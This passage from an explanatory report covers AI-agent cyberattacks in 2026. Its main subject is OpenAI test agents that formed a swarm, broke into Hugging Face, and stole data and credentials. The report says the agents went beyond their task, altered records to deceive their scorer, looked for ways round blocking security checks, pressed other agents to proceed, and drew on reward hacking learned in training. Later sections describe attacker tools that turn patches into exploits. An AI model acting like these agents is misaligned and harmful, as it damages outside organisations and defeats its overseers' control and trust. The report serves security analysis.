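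| 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Taking data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The total therefore covers more than the actions inside Hugging Face. More than a quarter came before 11 July, when the agents first got in, which leaves about 12,700 for the three days of the intrusion. But the total leaves out any actions whose records Hugging Face couldn't recover. Hugging Face worked mainly from logs on a single outside machine, a sandbox that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left exposed and the agents had taken over as a base.

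### From separate agents to a swarm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each intended to work alone. About 1,200 of them found the message board and so became a swarm. Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board up to 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack.

One agent had concluded that its task was impossible, because the program threw away the only data that the flaw could affect. It noticed traces of other agents in Artifactory and started the board with a message asking for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

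About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the new agent took over as the main coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents that the reviewers picked at random, nine had received work that originally came from this coordinator.

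The agents built on each other's discoveries in the attack on Hugging Face. On 9 July the agent that had started the board asked whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. A second agent found some the next day and posted them. Early on 11 July the second agent worked out how to make a Hugging Face server reveal internal files. A third agent repeated the method and published it, and a fourth set up an area of the board for work on Hugging Face. The share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%. That afternoon a fifth agent ran the first command on a Hugging Face server and then became one of the attack's coordinators.

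This is close to the earlier example of 80 agents that each start from the furthest point the others have reached. No agent had to succeed at every step, because one agent's success at a step was enough for all of them. Nobody has run the same test without a message board, so the size of the advantage is unknown. Wijk and colleagues found that the group reached some results a single agent probably could not have, but they couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

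The group benefited most clearly from agents that gave up their own chances of success. An agent normally stopped running once it submitted its answer, so it could not see how OpenAI scored it. Some agents left behind small programs that reported on the scoring process to the board after the agents had stopped. This could ruin an agent's own result and helped only the others. Coordinators looked for agents that had little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. In one experiment, at another agent's urging, an agent tried to make its sandbox restart. It never came back, and others then warned the board not to repeat the test.

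### Duplicated work and missed signals

The swarm also wasted much effort. Its main coordinator reported "too many duplicate efforts". Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours, and nobody wrote to the first one. During the attack, one agent's programs kept posting results to a public dataset that another agent needed for its own commands, and the first agent ignored requests to pause. Some duplication was useful, because when a second agent repeated a method successfully, the others had better evidence that it worked, which is roughly what a validator provides.

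Agents developed rules for shared work, such as asking others to hold off or letting them veto a plan. These sometimes worked well. When a file managed by one agent disappeared, another agent announced a countdown, waited for objections and then replaced it. In another case, an agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, several began signing important messages cryptographically so that others could verify the sender. At least one recipient then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

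Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that some outside process shut them down. All eleven agents the researchers had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone by early that day, and activity on the board fell sharply. The remaining agents still joined Hugging Face's private network late that evening and downloaded the source code shortly after midnight.

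Many agents recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, but few held back. One refused to take part. Another considered emailing a dataset's owner from a hijacked account, but asked the board first and dropped the idea when a second agent objected. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In their search, the reviewers found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, but none in which it did. Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the automatic scorer.

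### Impossible tasks, persistence and training

OpenAI gives several explanations for the agents' behaviour, and the evidence is best for the role of impossible tasks. None of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These are 22% of the test, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the board had discussed n tasks, the share of each group that came up would be

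unsolved tasks: 0.93n / 198 = 0.0047n

other tasks: 0.07n / 700 = 0.0001n

An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. Part of this difference may be because an agent stops once it solves its task, while one with an unsolvable task can keep exploring until its budget runs out.

The number of impossible tasks is uncertain. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs, or at least 269, can't be exploited through the intended flaw. If so, OpenAI's models have produced correct flags for at least 70 tasks that can't be solved as intended, and agents had been getting credit for unintended solutions for some time. This could happen because OpenAI's scoring checked only the flag, not how the agent obtained it.

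Persistence made the problem worse. Agents with more room to reason were more likely to find the message board and join in. OpenAI had trained its research model to keep working on hard problems, which helps when a problem has a solution. If an agent could have declared its task impossible and stopped, it would have had less reason to search Artifactory for a workaround.

Training had also rewarded shortcuts. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw in the testing setup, copied the original and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious ones, such as those sharing data,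 rose sharply. The model had also trained during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned in May and June much of what it did in July.

OpenAI's fourth explanation is that agents adopted goals from one another. In one case, an agent noted that it should not harm real systems and paused before running code at Hugging Face. Another agent then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from another agent working on the same test. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents through an official tool, and some may have treated messages on the board as equally legitimate.

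These explanations are compatible, and none is sufficient alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement suggests that the problem was not limited to one experimental model, although its agents joined a board that the research model had already set up. Most of the evidence about training comes from OpenAI's reviews after the incident. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded it.

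### Stealing answers or learning how scoring worked

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's technical report similarly says that the models looked to cheat "by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues disagree about the main motive, having found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test would score them.

Greenblatt (2026), one of the reviewers, reports that within four hours the agents had developed a universal cheat that let them work out the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, so they spent days looking for a way to make a stolen flag look legitimate. OpenAI's version of the test didn't make this check, so any of the agents could have submitted the flag at once and received full marks.

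To compare the motives, the reviewers looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An AI analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts. Information about the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or past attempts for about 30%. These figures are rough because the reviewers didn't have time to check the classifications closely and because the motives overlap, since a record of a past attempt might reveal both the solution and how the scorer had judged it.

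A more basic weakness of the method is that the reviewers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The model made several mistakes that they didn't notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. OpenAI didn't pay for the review, but it supplied roughly $400,000 of free model use and could remove confidential details from the report.

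Even so, the reviewers' explanation is probably the better one for most agents, because it accounts for why agents that already had the flag continued the attack. OpenAI's blog post also supports it, describing agents that kept working to exploit Hugging Face days after finding the correct flag because they were worried about the scorer. Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions, and an agent that wanted to understand the scorer would have downloaded the same datasets as one that wanted solutions.

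Better protection for the solutions would have done little to prevent this attack, since the agents could work out the flags themselves. Telling the agents exactly how OpenAI would score the test might have removed their reason to attack Hugging Face, but it would also have encouraged them to submit the flags they had worked out.

### OpenAI's claim about its product safeguards

OpenAI says that the safeguards in its products "would have detected the Hugging Face incident as unsafe". It cites three kinds of evidence, some of it from experiments it calls preliminary. Testing the safeguards was outside the scope of the independent review, but Wijk and colleagues thought the filters against hacking would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

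These filters flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as high-risk. This is good evidence that a customer could not easily have run the same test with the filters on, so the filters would have prevented the attack mainly by blocking the test. It is weaker evidence that the filters can recognise an agent exceeding its task, because ExploitGym consists of hacking and they should flag it even when an agent stays within the rules.

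OpenAI also tested its models with the instructions and surrounding software from its products. In this new test, based on ExploitGym, their tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall to less than 1% of its previous level. The technical report attributes this result to the ChatGPT setup in one place and to the coding agent Codex in another. A hundredfold reduction would still leave seven of the 700 attackers. Seven agents would have shared far fewer discoveries, so the attack might well have failed, but a single agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract secrets from Hugging Face.

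The last safeguard is a second model that reviews risky actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI applied it to records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each case tested. But the agents in those records had worked without a reviewer, so the test can't show what they would have tried after being blocked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often looked for ways around automatic security checks that blocked their next step.

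OpenAI's claim is therefore plausible for its products, but it hasn't been tested against a live swarm. It also offers little reassurance about research, where companies run their strongest unreleased models and sometimes have to switch off safeguards to measure what the models can do. For this work, OpenAI now relies more on stricter isolation and on monitoring the models' reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. An alert alone might not have been enough, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

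### How Hugging Face investigated the attack

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI knew of it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through its security records and separate real signs of trouble from everyday noise. Several signals together revealed the attack, and SANS, a security training organisation, notes that each early probe had looked too minor to raise an alarm.

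Detection was still slower than the attack. The agents ran their first command on a Saturday afternoon and kept some access until Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from the hijacked Modal sandbox and matched them with its own records to work out what each command had done. The agents had split up and encrypted much of what they sent, and the logs contained a lot of irrelevant material. According to SANS, the agents' long written reasoning was mixed in with code from the test that looked like malicious software. A person would have needed days to read it all. Hugging Face gave more than 17,000 recorded events to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the sequence, listed the stolen credentials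 and separated real damage from false leads within hours.

Hugging Face first tried this with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face advised other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack, though it stressed that it wasn't arguing against safety filters. A small company like the furniture maker might struggle to follow this advice, since it would need suitable hardware and someone who knew how to use it.

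The analysis could not identify the attacker, and Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind the intrusion when it disclosed it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's agents had by then turned back to OpenAI's own network. On 19 July unusual activity there set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. Staff began shutting it down about five and a half hours after the alert, when the agents had already read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a research cluster.

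OpenAI's staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already cancelled credentials on the list because it had found them in its own investigation of the same intruder.

OpenAI later contributed to the *Anatomy*, a 23-page report (Fortune, 2026) that Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. The first disclosure had left open whether the attack affected customers' data, and the *Anatomy* reported that it affected only the five datasets and some records of search queries. The *Anatomy* also inferred the agents' motive, which the later review of their reasoning only partly confirmed.

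### Legal responsibility

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. In August Schneier, a security expert, asked why the US authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet. Its creator, Robert Morris, was convicted under the same law. The comparison is imperfect, because Morris released his program onto the internet on purpose, while OpenAI was trying to keep its agents from reaching the internet.

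The published investigations found no sign that anyone at OpenAI ordered or wanted the attack. They established that employees knew on 27 June that agents were misusing Artifactory, and on 5 July that agents had taken it over. None of the reports judges whether continuing after that was legally reckless or negligent, and they give outsiders little evidence for deciding. The independent reviewers had agreed not to examine how OpenAI handled the warnings, so almost everything known about those decisions comes from OpenAI.

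## Attack tools built from AI agents in late 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone intending it, but by the autumn of 2026 criminals and spies were deliberately using agents to break into systems, often with free tools that security testers had written. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes the first case Google had seen of attackers automating both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws. Two months earlier, Google had not observed any fully autonomous attacks on real targets, according to Riley's *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (2026).

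### How exploit_agent uses patches

Google found a tool called exploit_agent on a server that its operator had left exposed to the internet. The tool is a scaffold for several AI agents and connects to some of the leading models and to others that run locally. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the tool compares the code of popular web applications before and after each patch, looks for the flaw the patch removed, drafts an exploit and launches it.

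Suppose the furniture maker's online shop runs on such an application, and a new version adds a check that customers can open only their own orders. An agent that compares the two versions can concentrate on the few lines that changed, even though the application may have 200,000 lines of code. It finds the new check and infers that the old version will show any order to anyone. It then writes a request for someone else's order and sends it to shops that still run the old version.

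Security specialists call a flaw with a public patch an n-day. Riley reports that Google believes attackers may find it more efficient to use language models on n-days than on zero-days, because a patched flaw gives the model a limited amount of material to study. Earlier results support this. In DARPA's contest, language models were especially useful when the systems had information on which lines had changed, and more than half of Mythos Preview's attempts to exploit known Linux flaws succeeded.

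A fast exploit is worth more because users install patches slowly. If half of the remaining unpatched sites install a patch every ten days, the share still exposed after t days is

0.5^(t/10)

If half of the remaining unpatched sites install a fix every ten days, 38% would still be exposed to an exploit that takes two weeks to write, and 93% to one that takes a day. The ten days are only an example, but the one-day exploit is realistic. In late August, attackers were using two zero-days together against PaperCut print management servers. Once the flaws became public, security researchers used language models to write working exploits within a day. Four days after disclosure, another campaign began that hit hundreds of organisations. The security company GreyNoise, which tracked the campaign, believes those attackers also built their exploits with language models. In one case, they took control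 of an organisation's whole Windows network within minutes.

### "Without a human in the loop"

Google claims this was the first time attackers had used such tools to find and exploit flaws "without a human in the loop". The evidence is that the tool goes from a new patch to an attack without anyone's approval, and that Google found victims' stolen data on the same server.

Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes an attack with no human involvement at any stage of the intrusion, but the sentence he quotes from Google covers only finding and exploiting flaws. A person could have started any of the scripts that the server held for the later stages. These scripts explored internal networks, guessed passwords and installed webshells, which are hidden pages that let an intruder run commands on a web server. One script deleted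 webshells left by rival attackers.

The operator could also have obtained some of the stolen data by guessing passwords, which makes the data weaker evidence than it looks. Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The find is therefore good evidence that somebody had automated turning patches into attacks, but it gives little indication of how often the attacks worked.

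People still made several important choices. Somebody built the scaffold, decided which applications it should watch, connected it to models and presumably decided what to do with the stolen data. The operator also seems to have chosen the targets, because the victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education, though this might instead reflect where the applications were popular. GTG-1002's operators approved each exploit before Claude used it, which limited how fast attacks could follow each other, but exploit_agent removed that one human decision.

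Google linked the tool to Russian speakers because its files contain Russian comments, but named no group or state. One comment labels the keys for the language models "for auto-exploitation (exploit_agent pilot)", which suggests an early trial. Another is an instruction to enter the keys "right here, not in the chat". A coding assistant might address its user this way, so a model may have written part of the tool. Even then, the comments would suggest that the user communicated with the assistant in Russian. But people speak Russian in many countries, and anyone can plant a comment, so the language is weak evidence of who was responsible and no evidence that the Russian government was involved.

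Google's announcement of the findings, headlined *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), also promotes the company's AI defence product. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, was more restrained. He told Newsweek that most attackers were "still going after known, unfixed issues", only much faster and on a larger scale.

### Testing tools in attackers' hands

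Most attackers didn't build their own scaffold. Markovic lists five open-source tools that Google had seen attackers using: ARTEX, CAIRN, CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI and HexStrike AI. All five can find and exploit simple flaws and change tactics based on the target's responses.

Attackers easily adopted testers' tools because both groups need the same software, and a program cannot reliably check whether a target's owner has agreed to a test. A company such as XBOW can refuse a customer or block connections outside the agreed scope, but anyone can download an open-source tool, connect it to a model that rarely refuses requests, and remove its built-in limits. Using an existing tool also saves attackers the work of building a scaffold.

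ARTEX spread especially fast. On 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Two weeks earlier, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) had offered advice on handling intrusions that use ARTEX and similar tools. Between late August and early October, another attacker used a customised version of PentAGI to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia. An attacker used CAIRN in an intrusion in the American aerospace sector.

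Users of these tools include criminals seeking money and suspected Chinese spies. One group with links to China was building its own automated system, probably for espionage. A state group may want a private tool because defenders can download the public ones and learn what traces they leave.

### Attacks in Japan and Spain and on Perplexity

Other organisations reported attacks by agents that autumn. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three operations that TrendAI, Trend Micro's business security division, reconstructed from servers the attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) covers an attack that Perplexity, an AI search company, itself disclosed. Fadilpašić's *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability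 scans* (2026) covers the Spanish case.

| Target | Reported by | Work left to agents | Known result | Unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | TrendAI | Most stages, from reconnaissance to stealing data and writing reports | Agents tested the organisations for usable flaws | How many they broke into, and which models they used |
| Perplexity | Perplexity | Almost the whole attack | No access to internal services or private customer data | The outcome, except by Perplexity's own account |
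| Two unnamed companies | Perplexity | Almost the whole attack | Agents reportedly obtained cloud credentials | The companies' own accounts |
| A Spanish company | Fadilpašić | Scanning for flaws | The agent accessed files and data | Most details, since the investigation was still open on 17 September |

The attacker in the first case used CyberStrikeAI to divide the work among 44 agents, some of which could produce fake login pages in Japanese. The activity lasted a short time in October. The system wrote a report on each of the 19 organisations in the same format, with an index of the evidence, much as a commercial testing service would. TrendAI describes what happened to these organisations as "validation activity", so some of them may not have been broken into.

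In TrendAI's other two cases, people did more of the work. In one, an attacker used a language model to plan and to write tools during a 24-day campaign. The attacker got into a mapping server that still had its factory-set password, and stole land records, email data and Windows credentials. In the other, an experienced operator ran at least six campaigns in ten months and used AI only to write tools and scripts. The clearest theft in the three cases came from a campaign led by a person, who got in through a weakness that could be exploited without AI. TrendAI concluded that AI had given attackers a larger workforce, but that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

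Perplexity's attacker wanted credentials for Amazon's cloud, especially ones that would give access to two of the newest AI models. CAIRN ran the attack almost entirely on its own. At one point it sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Over the whole campaign it used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 intermediary addresses, so that no single account showed the full extent of the probing. If it had spread the 48,000 requests evenly over all 290 addresses, each would have sent only about one request every five seconds.

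The agent also tried to make Perplexity's servers fetch internal addresses, which would have exploited the same kind of flaw that Claude found for GTG-1002. When Perplexity blocked the obvious addresses, the agent tried several ways of disguising them. Every attempt failed because the server checked the real destination when it connected. Under the formula for repeated attempts, an attack with zero chance of success per attempt still has zero chance after thousands of attempts.

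Perplexity says its own agent product first flagged the activity, on 2 November. The attacker had created the first accounts between 24 and 28 October, so detection took between five and nine days. Perplexity's investigation then led to an exposed server with more than 10,000 files from the campaign, including material on the two other companies. Perplexity could see from these files that the agent had worked against those companies. The files are better evidence than a boast on a criminal forum, but they could contain the same kind of false successes that Claude reported to GTG-1002.

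Matthews reports that criminals steal access to paid AI services, then resell it or run models at the victim's expense, and that some victims faced more than $100,000 in charges in one day. Attackers could also use stolen access to run further attacks, as several groups had already done with stolen keys for Claude.

### Unauthorised payments in India

Agencies that receive reports from many victims give a broader view than single cases. By late November, Britain's NCSC had observed a "marked rise" in AI-driven attacks. India's national response team, CERT-In, described both the tools and the damage in more detail, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026).

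The attackers caused unauthorised payments at financial companies and at firms that handle payments for others, including some linked to the government. They generally changed business records or approval rules and let the normal process pay out, rather than attacking the payment software directly. At the furniture maker, an attacker might replace a timber supplier's bank details. The accounts department would then approve the next invoice as usual and pay the attacker, and no alarm would go off because every system would be working as intended.

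CERT-In did not disclose how much money was lost or which organisations paid it. India's Cybercrime Coordination Centre put the unauthorised transactions at crores of rupees (one crore is ten million rupees, or roughly $100,000). CERT-In found that agents had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. A company that checks its payments every evening might once have caught such a theft before the money left, but could now be too late.

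In a separate search for intruders, CERT-In found AI agents operating in Indian companies, government bodies and universities. The agents ran reconnaissance in parallel, changed their methods after errors and generated exploits for known flaws, partly by analysing patches. This resembles exploit_agent and suggests that the method isn't limited to one Russian-speaking operator. But the two accounts may not be fully independent, because CERT-In's advisory came out in the same week as Google's report and used a term, "agentic offensive frameworks", that Google had put in a title in October.

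CERT-In attributed a wave of attacks on financial firms to a group called Crafty Falcon, which used ARTEX, PentAGI, CAIRN and CyberStrikeAI. The agency had also disclosed that AI agents "under research and evaluation" had gone beyond their tasks and accessed systems without permission. An organisation that finds an AI agent in its network therefore can't assume that a criminal sent it.

### Zero-days in August

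Attackers are also exploiting more previously unknown flaws. Otto reports that Google counted 22 such zero-days in use in August 2026, up from an average of 11 a month earlier in the year and eight a month in 2025. The count comes from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), which concludes that AI is "measurably changing the pace" of discovery and exploitation.

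The jump is probably more than chance. If zero-days came to light independently at an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. In practice they come in clusters, so high months are more common than that. For example, the two PaperCut flaws that attackers used together in late August were probably both among the 22.

Even if the rise is real, AI may not have caused it. An attack is counted if it used a flaw before a patch existed, and usually only the attackers know how they found the flaw. The count also includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Defenders were searching for flaws and intrusions much harder in 2026, partly with AI, and could have caught attacks that they would have missed in 2025. AI could also have raised the count indirectly, because attackers holding a zero-day in reserve have good reason to use it soon if defenders are likely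 to find the same flaw with AI and patch it.

Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* provides direct evidence for at least one case, a zero-day exploit that the company believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely. Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the exploit first. This case makes it plausible that AI contributed to some of the 22, but it doesn't show how many. Successes by exploit_agent wouldn't normally add to the count, because that tool waits for a patch.

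### The PHP exploits that didn't work

The number of exploits is not a reliable measure of the danger. On 21 October, the makers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, released patches for two flaws that could let outsiders take over a web server. Within days hundreds of supposed exploits appeared, but most didn't work and were probably written by language models.

According to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026), dozens of experts had found no successful attack by 23 October. The public exploits relied on parts of a program being at fixed positions in memory, so they worked on developers' test machines but not on ordinary servers, where those positions are unpredictable. Whoever published them had apparently skipped the realistic testing that a good validator would have done.

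Broken exploits still take up defenders' time. Several companies reported attempts to exploit the flaws, and the security company Sophos reported a successful one but later retracted the report. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security company Expel, pointed out that some companies call any attempt "exploitation", even if the code could never have worked.

Skilled people can do more with a model than these failures suggest, since the failures mostly reflect people copying its first answer. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers at the company Calif had already used AI to help develop working exploits. VulnCheck also found a way around the memory protection, though its researcher Spencer McIntyre said this was "far from trivial". AI also helped make an old flaw urgent. PHP's maintainers had known about one of the two flaws since an audit in 2024,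 but work on a fix kept stalling, partly because nobody knew how to run commands through the flaw. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that the maintainers took the flaws more seriously after a review by AI companies that month.

Most of the expected website break-ins had not happened by 30 October. The memory protection helped prevent them, and companies and governments may have helped too by taking hundreds of websites offline on the day of the patches. Few owners had patched in the first day. On 22 October, the scanning company Censys counted more than 41 million PHP services on affected versions and about a million on a fixed one. Attackers were meanwhile scanning for vulnerable servers, so anyone who later obtained a reliable exploit could already have had a list of targets.

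### Speed and noise

Agents that try everything leave many traces. A human intruder who wanted to stay hidden would be unlikely to send 48,000 requests in 13 minutes. Google says current tools "trade stealth for velocity". In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) tracked several campaigns for the security company Palo Alto Networks and similarly found that the agents used standard tools and left distinct traces.

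But noise helps defenders only if someone responds before the attack is over. ITPro describes a case from Google's September report in which criminals took over an organisation's cloud servers, installed a system of several agents on them and ran a mass exploitation campaign in six hours. If nobody reads the alerts until morning, an attack that short can finish overnight. Spies who want to read a ministry's email for years have more to lose from being noticed, so today's public tools probably suit thieves better.

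Google expects the tools to become quieter as the models improve. The tools known so far may also be noisier than average, because investigators find careless attackers most easily. Google found exploit_agent on an exposed server, TrendAI reconstructed all three of its cases from exposed servers, and Perplexity learned of the two other companies the same way. None of these reports would include an operator who had secured the server.

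## Attacks and tests on critical infrastructure

Most of these attackers wanted data, money or computing power. An attacker who breaks into an electricity or water supplier might also be able to cut off a town's supply, which is why governments class such suppliers as critical infrastructure. By late November 2026, attackers using AI agents had broken into two infrastructure operators in Switzerland, and one model had completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system. Neither result means that agents can turn off a real town's water, because a supplier's office computers are largely separate from the machines that run its plant.

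### Office networks and control systems

A town's water company has an office network for email, invoices and customer records, and an industrial control system that runs its treatment works. Sensors measure the chlorine level and the pressure in the pipes, and programmable logic controllers respond by switching pumps or adjusting valves. AFCEA, an American association for military communications and electronics, describes these controllers as specialised industrial computers that also operate electrical breakers and gas valves. Staff monitor the process and can change its settings from a control room.

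A controller may stay in service for 20 years or more, far longer than an office computer. Many controllers use specialised protocols such as Modbus, which dates from 1979. The original version of Modbus can't check who sent a command, so a controller using it carries out commands from any device that can reach it. Patching is also difficult, because restarting a controller can mean stopping the process, and the company first has to test that the new software doesn't change how the plant behaves. The company may wait months for a planned shutdown, leaving a publicly known flaw unpatched.

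Operators make up for this mainly by separating the plant network from the office network. A firewall blocks most traffic between the two, and staff who need to cross it go through one closely monitored machine. Some sites install hardware that lets readings out of the plant but no commands in. The separation often has gaps, because office staff want live data from the plant and equipment suppliers want remote access for maintenance.

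An intruder who reaches a controller still faces physical limits. A relief valve opens when the pressure gets too high, regardless of what commands the pumps receive. Many plants also have separate safety controllers that stop the process when readings become dangerous, but attackers can target these too. Security Magazine's *MITRE Engenuity releases first ATT&CK evaluations for industrial control systems security tools* describes Triton, Russian malware aimed at safety systems and used in an attack that shut down a Saudi refinery. A shutdown is expensive, but the greater danger was that the refinery might have kept running with its safety system disabled.

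An intruder who breaks into a water company's office computers could encrypt every invoice while the pumps keep running. But an operator may stop supplying customers even when only its office computers are affected. In 2021 the American company Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline for several days after criminals encrypted some of its business computers, although it had no evidence that they had reached the pipeline's controls.

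### Five attacks in Switzerland

On 24 November 2026, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre, a namesake of the British agency, announced the country's first confirmed attacks with AI agents. Swiss NCSC's *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* reported that the agents had compromised the victim's IT systems in every case the agency knew of. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, gave less alarming figures in a broadcast interview, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026):

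| Target | Confirmed attacks | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure operators | 3 | 2 |
| Other organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 4 |

The agency didn't explain the change. It may have received a report of a failed attack between the two dates, or re-examined one of the earlier cases. It reported no major disruption.

The agency has not named the victims, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers. In its notice, the agency mentions ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI only as examples of available tools, so the attackers may have used others. The operators belong to at least two sectors, also unnamed. Swiss critical infrastructure includes telecommunications as well as electricity and drinking water, so the two successful attacks may not have involved electricity or water suppliers.

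The most important missing detail is how far the agents got. The notice mentions only IT systems, not control equipment. Italy and Britain issued similar warnings the same week, and The Hacker News's summaries of them don't mention an agent reaching control equipment either. An agent operating a real plant's controllers would be much more serious than anything these agencies described.

Four successes in five attacks are also weak evidence of how often such attacks work, because victims are more likely to notice and report a break-in than a failed attempt. Suppose agents attack 100 organisations and get into eight. If four of those eight report the break-in and only one of the other 92 reports a failed attack, the agency knows of five attacks, four of them successful, although the true success rate is 8%. The agency's warning that it expects more successful attacks is easier to support, because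 the number of successes also depends on how many organisations the agents attack.

The agency also reported that the number of AI agents accessible over the internet, such as ARTEX, had almost doubled since October. The Hacker News interprets this as the number of available tools. It could also be the number of running copies that scanners can see, which would be better evidence of use, but neither number measures attacks.

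*Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Schütz's reassurance that AI agents "cannot get into a system" without a flaw. This is nearly true by definition if an easily guessed password counts as a flaw, and the agency's notice lists such passwords among the weaknesses that agents exploit. The statement is useful as advice because operators can remove many of these weaknesses, but few organisations have removed them all.

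The agency wants companies to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. The water company could do this for its remote-login page, but rarely for a controller it can restart only during a shutdown, so it has to keep that controller off the internet.

### The Last Ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what agents could do inside such networks. It builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords like those in real organisations. Its corporate range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines in four subnets. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the attack.

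*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent starts with access to a network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack's 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, include stealing credentials, moving laterally through the network and working out how a program functions without its source code. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, which cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

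Results improved quickly during 2026. The table also covers Cooling Tower, the institute's industrial range:

| Model | Results published | Average steps on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on The Last Ones | Complete attacks on Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 16 of 32 | None | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | May | Not given | 3 of 10 | None |
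| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | Not given | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July | Not given | 8 of 10 | None |

The April figures come from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and the May figures from its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic published AISI's findings on Opus 5. Each model had only ten attempts, so chance could explain much of the difference between three successes and six.

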